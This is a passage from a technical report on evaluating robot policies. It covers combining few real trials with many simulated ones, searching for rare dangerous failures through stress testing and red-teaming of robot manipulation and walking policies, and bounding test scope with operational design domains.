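For a safety claim, the missing failures weaken even a perfect record. Suppose a certain failure would occur in a share p of real rollouts, and the world model shows it with probability c whenever it would really occur. If n generated rollouts contain no such failure, the rule of three gives

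p ≤ 3/(cn).

3,000 rollouts without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if c = 1. The limit would be 1 in 100 with c = 0.1, roughly the figure for the cup task before the repair, and about 1 in 670 with c = 0.67, the figure after the repair. If the world model never shows a particular failure, c is zero and no number of rollouts can put a limit on its rate.

The value of c differs between kinds of failure, and measuring it requires real failures for comparison. A team can drop cups on purpose to find out how often its world model shows a dropped cup, but it can't make a gripper hit a child to measure c for that kind of failure.

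## How can a few real trials correct many simulated ones?

A simulator that scores a policy too high is still useful if the tester can use paired trials to measure how far off it is. The statistical method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which was written to help scientists combine a few careful measurements with many easily obtained predictions from a machine-learning model. In robot testing, the real trials are the measurements and the simulated ones are the predictions.

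### A worked correction

Let R be the result of a real trial and S the result of its simulated counterpart, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average of R equals the average of S plus the average of R − S. A tester can estimate the first average from a large number N of simulated runs, and the second from a small number n of pairs:

estimate = (1/N) Σ_j S_j + (1/n) Σ_i (R_i − S_i).

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further trials, each run both on the real robot and in simulation, it succeeds 30 times on the robot and 39 times in simulation. The average difference is (30 − 39)/50, or −18 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 18, or 62 per cent.

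The real trials alone gave 60 per cent. The combined estimate is two points higher because the policy succeeded in 78 per cent of the paired simulations and 80 per cent of the others, which suggests that the 50 paired conditions were slightly harder than average. The simulator's average overestimate cancels out, however large it is. But the pairs must be randomly sampled from the same conditions as the other simulated runs, and each policy needs its own pairs.

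### When simulation makes the estimate worse

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be less precise than the real trials alone. Its variance is

σ_S²/N + σ_D²/n,

where σ_S² is the variance of the simulated results and σ_D² is the variance of the difference D = R − S. With 1,000 simulated runs the first term is tiny, so the precision depends almost entirely on σ_D².

D is 1 or −1 when the two results in a pair disagree, and 0 when they agree. If 11 of the 50 pairs disagree, the average of D² is 0.22. Subtracting the square of the average difference, 0.18², leaves a variance of 0.19. Real trials alone have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the simulator helps. But the same totals of 30 and 39 successes could also come from 21 disagreements, and the variance would then be 0.39, higher than for real trials alone.

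| | Variance per real trial | 95 per cent interval | Equivalent number of real trials alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs, 11 disagree | 0.19 | 50 to 74% | 61 |
| 50 real trials alone | 0.24 | 46 to 74% | 50 |
| 50 pairs, 21 disagree | 0.39 | 45 to 79% | 30 |

With 21 disagreements between the real and simulated results, using the simulator is as bad as throwing away 20 real trials. If the two sets of results were unrelated, one would expect about 22 disagreements.

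More simulated runs would barely narrow the interval in either case. With 11 disagreements, even infinitely many simulated runs would only narrow it from 62 ± 12.3 to 62 ± 12.0.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce the damage from a poor simulator by giving the simulated results a weight λ:

estimate = (real average) + λ × (average of the N simulated runs − average of the n paired simulations).

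A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The best weight is

λ = Cov(R, S) / [(1 + n/N) σ_S²].

In the example, this is about 0.66 with 11 disagreements, and the variance per real trial falls to 0.17. With 21 disagreements, it is about 0.07, and the variance stays at about 0.24.

As a rule of thumb, with the best weight and plenty of simulated runs, the number of real trials needed falls by a fraction of roughly ρ², where ρ is the correlation between paired results (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*). With 11 disagreements, ρ is 0.55, so a tester would need about 30 per cent fewer real trials.

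This ρ is calculated from individual trials, so it can be much lower than the correlations between policies' average scores that simulator papers report. In Hickok's tests of a small robot arm, the correlation was 0.90 across policies but 0.46 across the 225 individual pairs. A correlation of 0.46 would save about a fifth of the real trials.

The tester also has to estimate λ from the same few pairs. *PPI++* says that the weighted intervals always improve on those from real data alone, but its proof assumes many measurements. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that for small samples of normally distributed data, weighting helps only if ρ is greater than 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow.

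### SureSim and other tests on real robots

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied the unweighted method to robot arms under the name SureSim. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulated runs, they used up to about 2,100 models from an existing library. They scored each rollout with partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

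Some policies make random choices, so a real and a simulated rollout from the same starting position can easily end differently. To reduce this noise, the team used the same random seed for both and averaged 20 simulated rollouts from starting positions within a couple of centimetres of the real one.

They first tested a diffusion policy, which produces motions by gradually removing noise from random ones. It had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. They then tested π0, a predecessor of π0.5, after training it further on seven objects. The table shows averages over 100 random selections of 60 pairs.

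| Policy and test | Average real score | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, each "pair" was an object tried from five positions, so 60 pairs took 300 real rollouts. The variances suggest a saving of about 40 per cent, more than the team measured. The measured saving was probably smaller because SureSim uses more cautious intervals, which are valid for any number of trials.

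In the last row, the team had removed the hardest starting position. π0 then nearly always succeeded, leaving little variation for the simulator to predict, and the simulated failures only added noise. This is a serious limitation, because a policy ready for deployment should also succeed nearly every time.

The extra simulated objects may also have been harder than the real ones. In the test with four positions, π0 averaged 0.82 on the simulated copies of real objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although π0 averaged 0.83 in the real trials. The method attributes this gap to chance in the choice of real objects, but an unrepresentative library could equally explain it. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

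*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a weighted version of the method to self-driving cars, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. It estimated how close the car came to other vehicles at intersections from 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 extra simulated runs. The correlation within pairs was 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from about 800 real drives.

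The result was very different for a four-legged robot, whose real and simulated errors in following speed commands had a correlation of 0.07. Adding 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by less than 1 per cent. The team then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, and the variance fell by only 6 per cent overall.

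### Why a ranking can survive large errors

Simulator errors that affect two policies equally don't change their ranking. To make this precise, let J(A) be policy A's average real score, Ĵ(A) its simulated one, and E(A) = J(A) − Ĵ(A) the simulator's error. For two policies,

[J(A) − J(B)] − [Ĵ(A) − Ĵ(B)] = E(A) − E(B).

Only the difference between the two errors matters, so both can be large.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, trace these errors back to individual steps:

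E(A) = (1/(1 − γ)) × average of b_A(s, a).

Here b_A is the simulator's error in a single step, in both the immediate reward and the predicted value of what follows. The average is over the situations s and actions a that policy A produces in the real environment, and γ is the discount factor from reinforcement learning. The errors of two policies therefore cancel if the simulator makes similar mistakes for both and they encounter similar situations, but may not cancel if, for example, one policy slides a mug and the other lifts it.

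The experiments used two simple simulated control tasks, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker, with 45 policies for each. No robot was involved. A physics simulator stood in for reality, and a learned model stood in for the simulator. The learned model correctly ranked about 98 per cent of the pairs of cheetah policies and 90 per cent of the pairs of walker policies. When two policies came from the same training run, the model's error in estimating the difference in their performance was about a tenth of the sum of their separate errors for the walker, and about two thirds for the cheetah.

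A few real trials should be enough to correct the simulated gap between two policies if the model makes the same error for both when they start from the same conditions. In matched trials, however, the correlation between the two policies' errors was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.09 for the walker. Policies that start in the same place soon do different things, so the model's errors in any one trial differ even when their averages are similar. With eight real trials per comparison, the method could certify a choice in 13 per cent of cheetah cases and in none for the walker.

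### The luckiest of many candidates

Picking the best of many simulated scores favours lucky errors, just as training in a simulator does. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives its expected size as

(1 − h²) σ κ_K,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ_K is how far the highest of K random draws typically lies above the average, in standard deviations.

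Suppose a developer simulates 20 checkpoints whose real success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the errors in their simulated scores also have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then the scores have a standard deviation (σ) of 7.1 points, half of their variance comes from real differences (h² = 0.5), and the highest of the 20 scores is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean (κ = 1.87). The winner can therefore be expected to score about 13 points above the average checkpoint but really be only 6.6 points better. It is still a sensible choice, but its simulated score is a poor forecast of its real success rate.

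With only 100 simulated rollouts per checkpoint, chance would produce errors of about that size. Fresh simulated rollouts of the winner would remove the resulting bias, but not errors from the simulator itself. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes this point about predictive models in general. If the simulator makes a gripper too sticky, a checkpoint that relies on stickiness will score well again in every new batch. The developer therefore needs paired trials of the winner that were not used to choose it.

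In Ariq and Ahmad's walker task, the chosen policy fell further short of the best one available as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32, but in the cheetah task the choice was nearly perfect throughout. Ariq and Ahmad also trained ten policies for each task a little further inside the learned model. One cheetah policy's score in the physics simulator fell from 329 to 150, while its score in the learned model rose from 372 to 373.

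### Dangerous events that the pairs don't contain

The same formula can estimate a rate of harm if R and S record harm instead of success. Suppose the robot hits someone in 2 of 1,000 simulated runs, but hits nobody in 50 paired trials, either in reality or in simulation. The difference within every pair is zero, so the corrected rate is 0.2 per cent, the same as the simulator's original estimate.

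The variance formula makes this worse. If the sample contains no differences, the formula estimates σ_D² as zero, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to about 0.5 per cent. Yet by the rule of three, 50 real trials without harm are compatible with a harm rate of up to 6 per cent. SureSim avoids this false precision because its intervals allow for differences that the sample missed, but it can't supply the missing evidence. Luo and colleagues also warn that a method focused on average performance may miss safety-critical problems.

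Paired real and simulated trials from ordinary conditions can also give the wrong correction for dangerous conditions. On ManiGuard's crowded table, the simulator showed no rule violations. A tester who had paired trials only in the usual scene would have corrected the altered scene's violation rate from 0 to about 4 per cent, but the real rate was 59 per cent.

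## How can rare and dangerous failures be searched for?

Dangerous events are rare in ordinary trials, so testers have to make them happen more often. To estimate how often a policy fails, they then have to correct for this increase. They can skip the correction and choose situations freely if they only want to find failures for engineers to fix.

### Estimating a rate of one in 10,000

If a tester runs a policy n times in randomly chosen situations and counts the failures, the standard error of the estimated failure rate, as a share of the true rate p, is

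√((1 − p)/(np)).

Estimating a failure rate of one in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about a million runs, of which about 100 would fail.

Importance sampling can need far fewer runs. The tester draws situations x from a distribution q(x) that contains plenty of dangerous ones. Each failure then gets a weight that depends on f(x), how common its situation is in real use:

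estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ_i F_i · f(x_i)/q(x_i),

where F_i is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone reaches across the robot's path in one job out of 1,000, and the robot hits their hand in a tenth of those jobs, so the true rate of hits is one in 10,000. If a simulated person reaches across in half of 2,000 runs, the robot will hit the hand about 100 times. Each hit gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/2,000, which is one in 10,000. The relative error is about 10 per cent. Without making the reach more frequent, the simulation would need about a million runs to get the same error.

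A wrong guess about which situations are dangerous can ruin the estimate. If the robot also hit someone in a single run without a reach, that hit would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate elevenfold. The estimate also depends on an accurate f(x). If people actually reach across in one job out of 100, the true rate of hits is ten times the estimate. And if the simulator adds random camera noise at hundreds of steps, each weight is a product of hundreds of ratios, so a few runs can account for most of the total.

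Splitting avoids these weights by breaking a rare event into stages. Suppose the gripper comes within 30 centimetres of a person's hand in a tenth of runs. A tenth of those runs come within 10 centimetres, a tenth of those come within 3 centimetres, and a tenth of those touch the hand. The tester runs 3,600 rollouts and saves the simulator's state each time the gripper reaches 30 centimetres. The next 3,600 rollouts start from copies of those saved states, with new random noise, and the tester repeats the process at 10 and 3 centimetres. Multiplying the four shares gives a contact rate of one in 10,000. At best, 14,400 runs are enough for a relative error of 10 per cent, and most of them start partway through.

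Splitting requires a simulator that can restore an exact state, because a real robot arm and a person cannot be returned to the same instant. It also needs a good measure of how close a run is to failure. If that measure is the distance between the robot and the person, splitting could miss a robot that knocks a pan onto someone from a metre away, because the run would never pass the 30-centimetre stage. Both methods estimate the failure rate of the simulated robot, including any failures caused by faults in the simulator.

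### The likeliest path to a failure

Researchers developed adaptive stress testing to find failures in aircraft and cars. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which applied it to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method needs no knowledge of how the tested system works inside. A search program controls the surroundings instead. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement, and the tested system responds. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the goal as

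maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E,

where s is the state of the simulation, a is the disturbance, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions.

The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. Reinforcement learning can therefore score the search program at every step, with a small penalty for ordinary noise and a large one for a very unlikely event. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) also lists a fixed penalty for runs that don't end in failure, and an optional term that distinguishes between those runs. This term could be the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, so that a near miss scores better than an uneventful run.

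*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used the method on a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it on flight software under development, where it found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it to. Another version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit a developer comparing a newly retrained policy with the previous one.

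The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end in failure, so finding the most likely path isn't enough to calculate it. If 1,000 such paths each had a probability of one in a million, the rate would be one in 1,000. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search also tends to find failures the system could not have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. For a robot arm, an unavoidable failure might be a child running into it while it is standing still. Corso and colleagues built knowledge of driving into the reward, and the search then found a wider range of failures.

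### Edited photographs and altered shapes

Manipulation policies can fail because of how a scene looks, how an object is shaped or how someone words a request. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predicted how visual changes would affect a policy without running it under those changes. Their system, RoboART, takes photographs from the start of ordinary episodes and uses an image editor to change one thing, such as the lighting. It measures how far the policy's internal representation of each edited photograph lies from those of its training images, and counts photographs beyond a threshold as anomalies. The team sets the threshold so that the share of anomalies among ordinary photographs matches the policy's failure rate in ordinary conditions. The predicted success rate under a new condition is 1 minus the share of anomalies among the photographs edited to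 show that condition.

More than 500 real trials tested RoboART's predictions for two grasping policies under 12 conditions. Both policies succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10 per cent, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that table height would matter much more. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 real trials of each policy per condition, chance alone could account for an error of up to about 9 points.

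The team also used the predictions to guide training. Collecting about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART predicted to be worst raised success in those conditions two- to sevenfold. However, RoboART can't detect a danger that isn't visible in the photograph, such as an object that is heavier than it looks, and it can't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones.

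*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for object shapes that make a policy fail. A vision-language model, or a person, picks points on a 3D model of the object, and a program moves them, bending the surface smoothly with them. The policy then tries a batch of altered shapes in a simulator. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, alters them slightly and repeats the test. Across 22 household objects, the resulting shapes cut a grasping program's success rate by 76 per cent on average. Random changes to the same kind of points cut it by 65 per cent, so the guided search was only moderately better.

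The team then 3D-printed four of the shapes and tested them on real arms, with 40 trials for each plug and 20 for each of the other objects.

| Object | Success with original shape | Success with altered shape | Altered shape, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first altered shape | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Plug, second altered shape | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | Not tested |
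| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | Not tested |

In simulation, the policy had succeeded 25 per cent of the time with one altered plug and 45 per cent with the other, close to the real results. The further training also took place in simulation. Goel and colleagues warn that transfer may work less well for other tasks and objects.

### Rewording the request

A policy can also fail because someone words a request in an unfamiliar way. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to write instructions from a picture of the scene and a short description of the task. The policy tries them in a simulator, and the instructions it fails to carry out become examples for the next round. To keep the instructions varied, the team generates five sets each time and uses the most diverse.

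On CALVIN, a benchmark of 27 tasks, a policy's success rate fell from 90 per cent with the original instructions to 53 per cent with the new ones. On RLBench, another benchmark, it fell from 79 to 3 per cent. OpenVLA picked up a drinks can in 76 per cent of attempts with the standard instruction and in 31 per cent with the new ones. These policies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may cope better.

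Some of the failures may come from the test rather than the robot. For example, one of the worst-scoring instructions was "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", which the paper lists under the task of pushing something into a drawer, so a robot that followed it exactly would still fail the task.

Karnik and colleagues also looked for dangerous behaviour. When told to rotate a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place, one policy knocked objects off the table. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would have allowed this instruction. They give examples of such behaviour but don't report how often it occurs.

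In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried to predict failures in untested conditions. They ran a policy under known changes, such as different lighting and object colours, and trained a network to place conditions with similar outcomes close together on a map. A reinforcement-learning program then explored the map and earned a reward for reaching areas of failure. Each step of this search takes place on the map, so it doesn't require running the policy again.

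Given pairs of one success and one failure, RoboMD picked out the failure 81 per cent of the time, averaged over three tasks. The best vision-language model tested scored 54 per cent, where chance is 50. Further training on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised a policy's accuracy from 68 to 93 per cent, while training on all the known failures, about seven times as much data, raised it to 85. Some points on RoboMD's map don't correspond to any physically possible scene, so predicted failures still need to be tested.

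### Knocking over walking robots

A walking robot can survive many random pushes and still fall to a particular sequence of small ones. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network, the adversary, to make a simulated ANYmal robot fall. They rewarded the adversary for tilting and shaking the robot and penalized it for every moment the robot stayed up. When they instead rewarded it for lowering the walking policy's own training reward, the adversary failed to make the robot fall.

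Four standard tests that used random pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same limit, made the robot fall every time. By the rule of three, random pushes would cause a fall in fewer than 0.3 per cent of trials, so the policy does withstand them, but they almost never produce the particular sequences that make it fall.

People also struggled to find these sequences. The team gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock over the simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded. The fastest of the three took 4 seconds on average, while an adversary with similarly limited information took 1.4 seconds.

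The team then attacked a sturdier policy, from a winning entry in a robotics competition held underground. The adversary could send misleading commands, falsify the robot's sense of orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. No single attack made the robot fall, but any two together did. The real robot also lost its balance when the team replayed the misleading commands and orientation errors on it. When the orientation errors were limited to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality. After further training against the adversary, it withstood errors of up to 5 degrees in both.

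The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (February 2026) still cites this study as its quantitative evidence that such attacks work. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), the newest adversarial test of a humanoid, examines deliberate sabotage. Some automated agents write programs that forge the robot's sensor readings and commands, while others write defences. The humanoid reached its goal in all 16 episodes without an attack. Attacks disrupted 30 of 40 episodes when there was no defence. When there was a defence, the humanoid reached its goal in 25 of 120 attacked episodes.

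Other 2026 studies of humanoids use pushes of a chosen strength and don't search for the worst ones. In *iGPC* (2026), pushes that changed the robot's speed by 2.5 to 3 metres a second made it fall in 17 per cent of 512 trials when it could grab a rail, and in 40 per cent under a comparison policy that used only its legs. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest push at which a humanoid still succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which its training method raised by 17 per cent. In *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026), a real humanoid withstood all ten pulls on its hand. Even for pulls of that kind, ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

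### The hand beside the red block

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* searched for dangerous behaviour in generated video. The team created pictures of a tabletop, each with a request for the robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, kept only scenes that contained a hazard, such as a sharp knife or a full glass, and in which working out the safe action required both the picture and the request. Each scene also had to leave something unclear or include a person. For example, a request to "pick up the bottle" might refer to several bottles, one of them unsafe, or a knife might be safe to lift only by its handle.

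The team wanted cases where the danger depends on what the policy does, so they left out requests that are plainly dangerous, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device. A separate filter could block those without anyone running the policy.

They then ran the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes. In one scene, described earlier, the gripper touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, scissors lay on an open laptop, and the request was "close the laptop". The robot closed it without moving the scissors first, which could break the screen.

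The team rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This check was needed because the dangerous contact in the video could have been an error by the world model. Both failures depend mainly on where the arm goes, which world models reproduce better than contact. The video couldn't show whether the screen would crack. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, so the search would miss a danger that takes longer to develop, such as a cloth left near a hot stove.

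### Steering a world model towards failure

World models tend to show success where a real robot would fail, so a few generated videos may contain no failures. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing the random noise from which the world model starts each video. With the same first image and robot motion, changing the noise can determine whether coffee beans stay in their bag or spill.

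The user describes the unwanted event in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". The world model generates a video, and a vision-language model judges whether the event occurs. The program then adjusts the noise ε to raise the score

log P(yes) − log P(no) + C(ε),

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the vision-language model gives to each answer. For a robot arm, the program does this ten times, adjusting 57,600 noise values at once. The term C(ε) penalises noise that no longer looks random, for example because its values form a pattern. Without it, the world model can produce failures that couldn't happen. In a test with a simple simulated car whose possible paths the team could calculate, removing C(ε) led to many false alarms.

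On 100 recorded robot motions that had ended in failure, steering raised the share that the world model showed as failures from 54 to 94 per cent. The test included no successful motions, so a model that always showed failure would have scored 100 per cent. Other examples suggest that steering doesn't simply force a failure, since it didn't produce a spill from a closed coffee bag or from an open bag of sticky candies.

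Seo and colleagues also used the method to improve π0.5. They trained it further on successful demonstrations but gave less weight to those that failed in the steered videos, such as ones where the robot dropped an open bag from high above the table. The policy's success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent.

StressDream can only find failures that the world model can generate. A world model that had not been trained on car crashes didn't generate them even with steering. Each video also takes several minutes to generate, and the user has to know what kind of failure to ask for.

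### Impossible scenes and false failures

All these searches may find scenes that would never occur. Almost any robot will fall if pushed hard enough, so the searches need realistic limits. Shi and colleagues chose a limit of 3 degrees partly because the real robot's estimate of its orientation was wrong by almost that much on a flat indoor floor. In some searches, Goel and colleagues capped the average distance the chosen points could move, and the grasping program's success still fell by 58 per cent. Limits based on measured sensor errors are better supported than limits based on a language model's prediction of what a bottle might look like.

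A sequence can also be very unlikely even when every step is within the limits. Suppose the adversary causes a failure by making the orientation error point the wrong way at ten separate moments. If each of these errors had an independent 50% chance of occurring without the adversary, all ten would occur together in only about one in 1,000 attempts.

Another objection is that a failure found in simulation may be the simulator's fault rather than the policy's. Suppose a policy fails in one scene out of 10,000, while a simulator fault like the one that threw cans out of baskets affects one scene out of 1,000. A search that finds both equally easily would return about ten false failures for every real one. The search can exploit a simulator's errors to lower a policy's score, just as training can exploit them to raise it. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*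 (2026) taught simulated robots to lunge, dodge and dive by having them compete against each other, and warns that some of their unusual motions may exploit the simulator's contact model.

Rerunning the scene in another physics engine or with a shorter time step is an easy first check, but replaying it on hardware gives much better evidence, as with the printed plugs, the falsified orientation readings and the hand beside the block. One replay isn't enough if the failure is intermittent, because a policy that fails a scene one time in five will usually pass a single replay. For the most dangerous scenes, testers have to use props or dummies, which may not move or look like people.

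Replaying only the failures removes false alarms but can't reveal dangers the simulator missed. To find those, the tester also has to replay some scenes that looked safe.

A list of confirmed failures doesn't give a failure rate. OpenVLA succeeded 76 per cent of the time with the standard wording and 31 per cent with reworded instructions, but nobody knows how often people would use each wording, so neither figure is the success rate users would experience. Nobody knows how often robots would encounter the altered plugs either. If a developer collected real requests and measured how common each kind is, they could use importance sampling to estimate a failure rate from the failures found. To estimate how often a person reaches suddenly across the robot's path, the developer would have to observe people working near robots, and those people may behave differently once they are used to the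 machine.

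## How much testing is enough when a robot's tasks and surroundings are not bounded?

Developers of automated cars make testing manageable by limiting where and when the cars may drive. These limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), might restrict a car to mapped motorways in daylight without snow. The car has to work safely within its ODD and should not drive itself outside it.

### What a boundary makes possible

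Inside a boundary, testers can list the conditions, test the car in each and weight the results by exposure, meaning how common each condition is in use. If condition i makes up a share w_i of trips and the car fails in a share p_i of those trips, then

overall failure rate = Σ_i w_i p_i.

Suppose a car fails once in 100,000 dry trips, once in 20,000 rainy ones and once in 1,000 foggy ones. If 90 per cent of trips are dry, 9 per cent rainy and 1 per cent foggy, it fails about once in 43,000 trips, and fog causes over 40 per cent of the failures. Excluding fog from the car's operating domain would reduce the rate to about once in 73,000 trips.

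The sum is correct only if the list of conditions is complete, so testers also measure coverage. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), three yes-or-no features of a traffic scene give eight classes, so a recording that contains one class covers 12.5 per cent of them. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes collecting more than 200,000 motorway scenarios. It reports that coverage could reach 100 per cent under certain conditions, but leaves measuring whether the recordings themselves were complete to future work.

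Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, estimated how much data a complete set of traffic scenarios would require. They used a neural network to sort three-second clips of German motorway traffic into categories, then calculated how many clips they would need to be 95 per cent sure of having seen every category more common than a chosen frequency. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem.

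| Number of categories | To see all that occur once in 1,000 clips | Once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The amount of data needed depends largely on the rarest category and is often close to what the rule of three gives. Finer sorting needs more data because it creates rare categories. The 9,841 training clips were enough only for the least demanding case, with 64 categories and a frequency of one in 1,000. Roßberg and colleagues had also balanced the clips to make left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane about equally common, so the frequencies don't match those of real traffic. The clips contain only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so even a complete set could leave out conditions such as ice.

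Rare categories can also add up. A thousand unseen categories that each occur once in 100,000 clips would together make up 1 per cent of traffic.

### A lamp, a cord and a glass pitcher

A household robot that accepts any instruction has no fixed limit on its tasks, and even one instruction can cover very different tasks. Yang and colleagues note that "retrieve the mug" is fairly simple if the mug is in front of the robot, but requires a search if the mug is in a closed cabinet.

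Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. Even if the robot has handled lamps and pitchers many times and keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, it can still drag the pitcher off the table. A tester who checked lamps and pitchers separately would miss this danger, because it comes from how the two are connected. A home with 100 objects has 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair can be arranged in many ways.

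The danger can also depend on earlier events. In another of their examples, a robot is interrupted while rinsing paint out of a cloth and is later asked to wipe a pale chair. The cloth is folded, so the camera can't show whether paint remains.

How often a robot would encounter a given hazard is also unknown. Nobody has measured how often lamp cords catch on glassware, or how often people would ask a robot to move the lamp. Their requests would probably change as they learned what the robot could do. ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal-care robots, covers intended and reasonably foreseeable use, but it is hard to say which uses are unforeseeable for a robot that takes any instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, attributes the safety problems of household robots more to the unstructured home environment than to the types of task.

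### Listing the changes instead of the situations

Testers can instead take a task the robot already does and list the ways it could change. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts from tasks such as "put carrot on plate" and classifies changes by whether they affect the images (visual), the instruction (semantic) or the motion the robot needs to make (behavioural). A new tablecloth is a purely visual change, and asking for "the orange object" is a purely semantic one. Swapping the carrot for a courgette and naming the courgette in the instruction is all three. There are seven possible combinations, which the paper divides into 22 narrower types of change.

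More than 1,600 real trials, planned using the taxonomy, covered 14 of these types. Openly released policies often performed poorly under semantic changes, even though they were built on models trained on huge amounts of text.

The taxonomy also makes gaps in testing easier to spot. A heavier or more fragile carrot may look the same as the original but need different handling, and such hidden properties help determine whether a robot breaks something. Only two of the 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy studies in the team's comparison varied these properties, and the team's own benchmark for single-armed robots did not.

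A list of types doesn't specify which tablecloths to try or how common each change is. Gao and colleagues also mainly consider short tasks with one change at a time.

### What happens when testers change one thing

Several benchmarks make such changes to LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many policies succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved almost imperceptibly. When they moved the objects further or altered the task, success rates often fell to nearly zero, and in some tests to zero. Policies reached for objects that were no longer there, and behaved much the same when the instruction was replaced with random letters.

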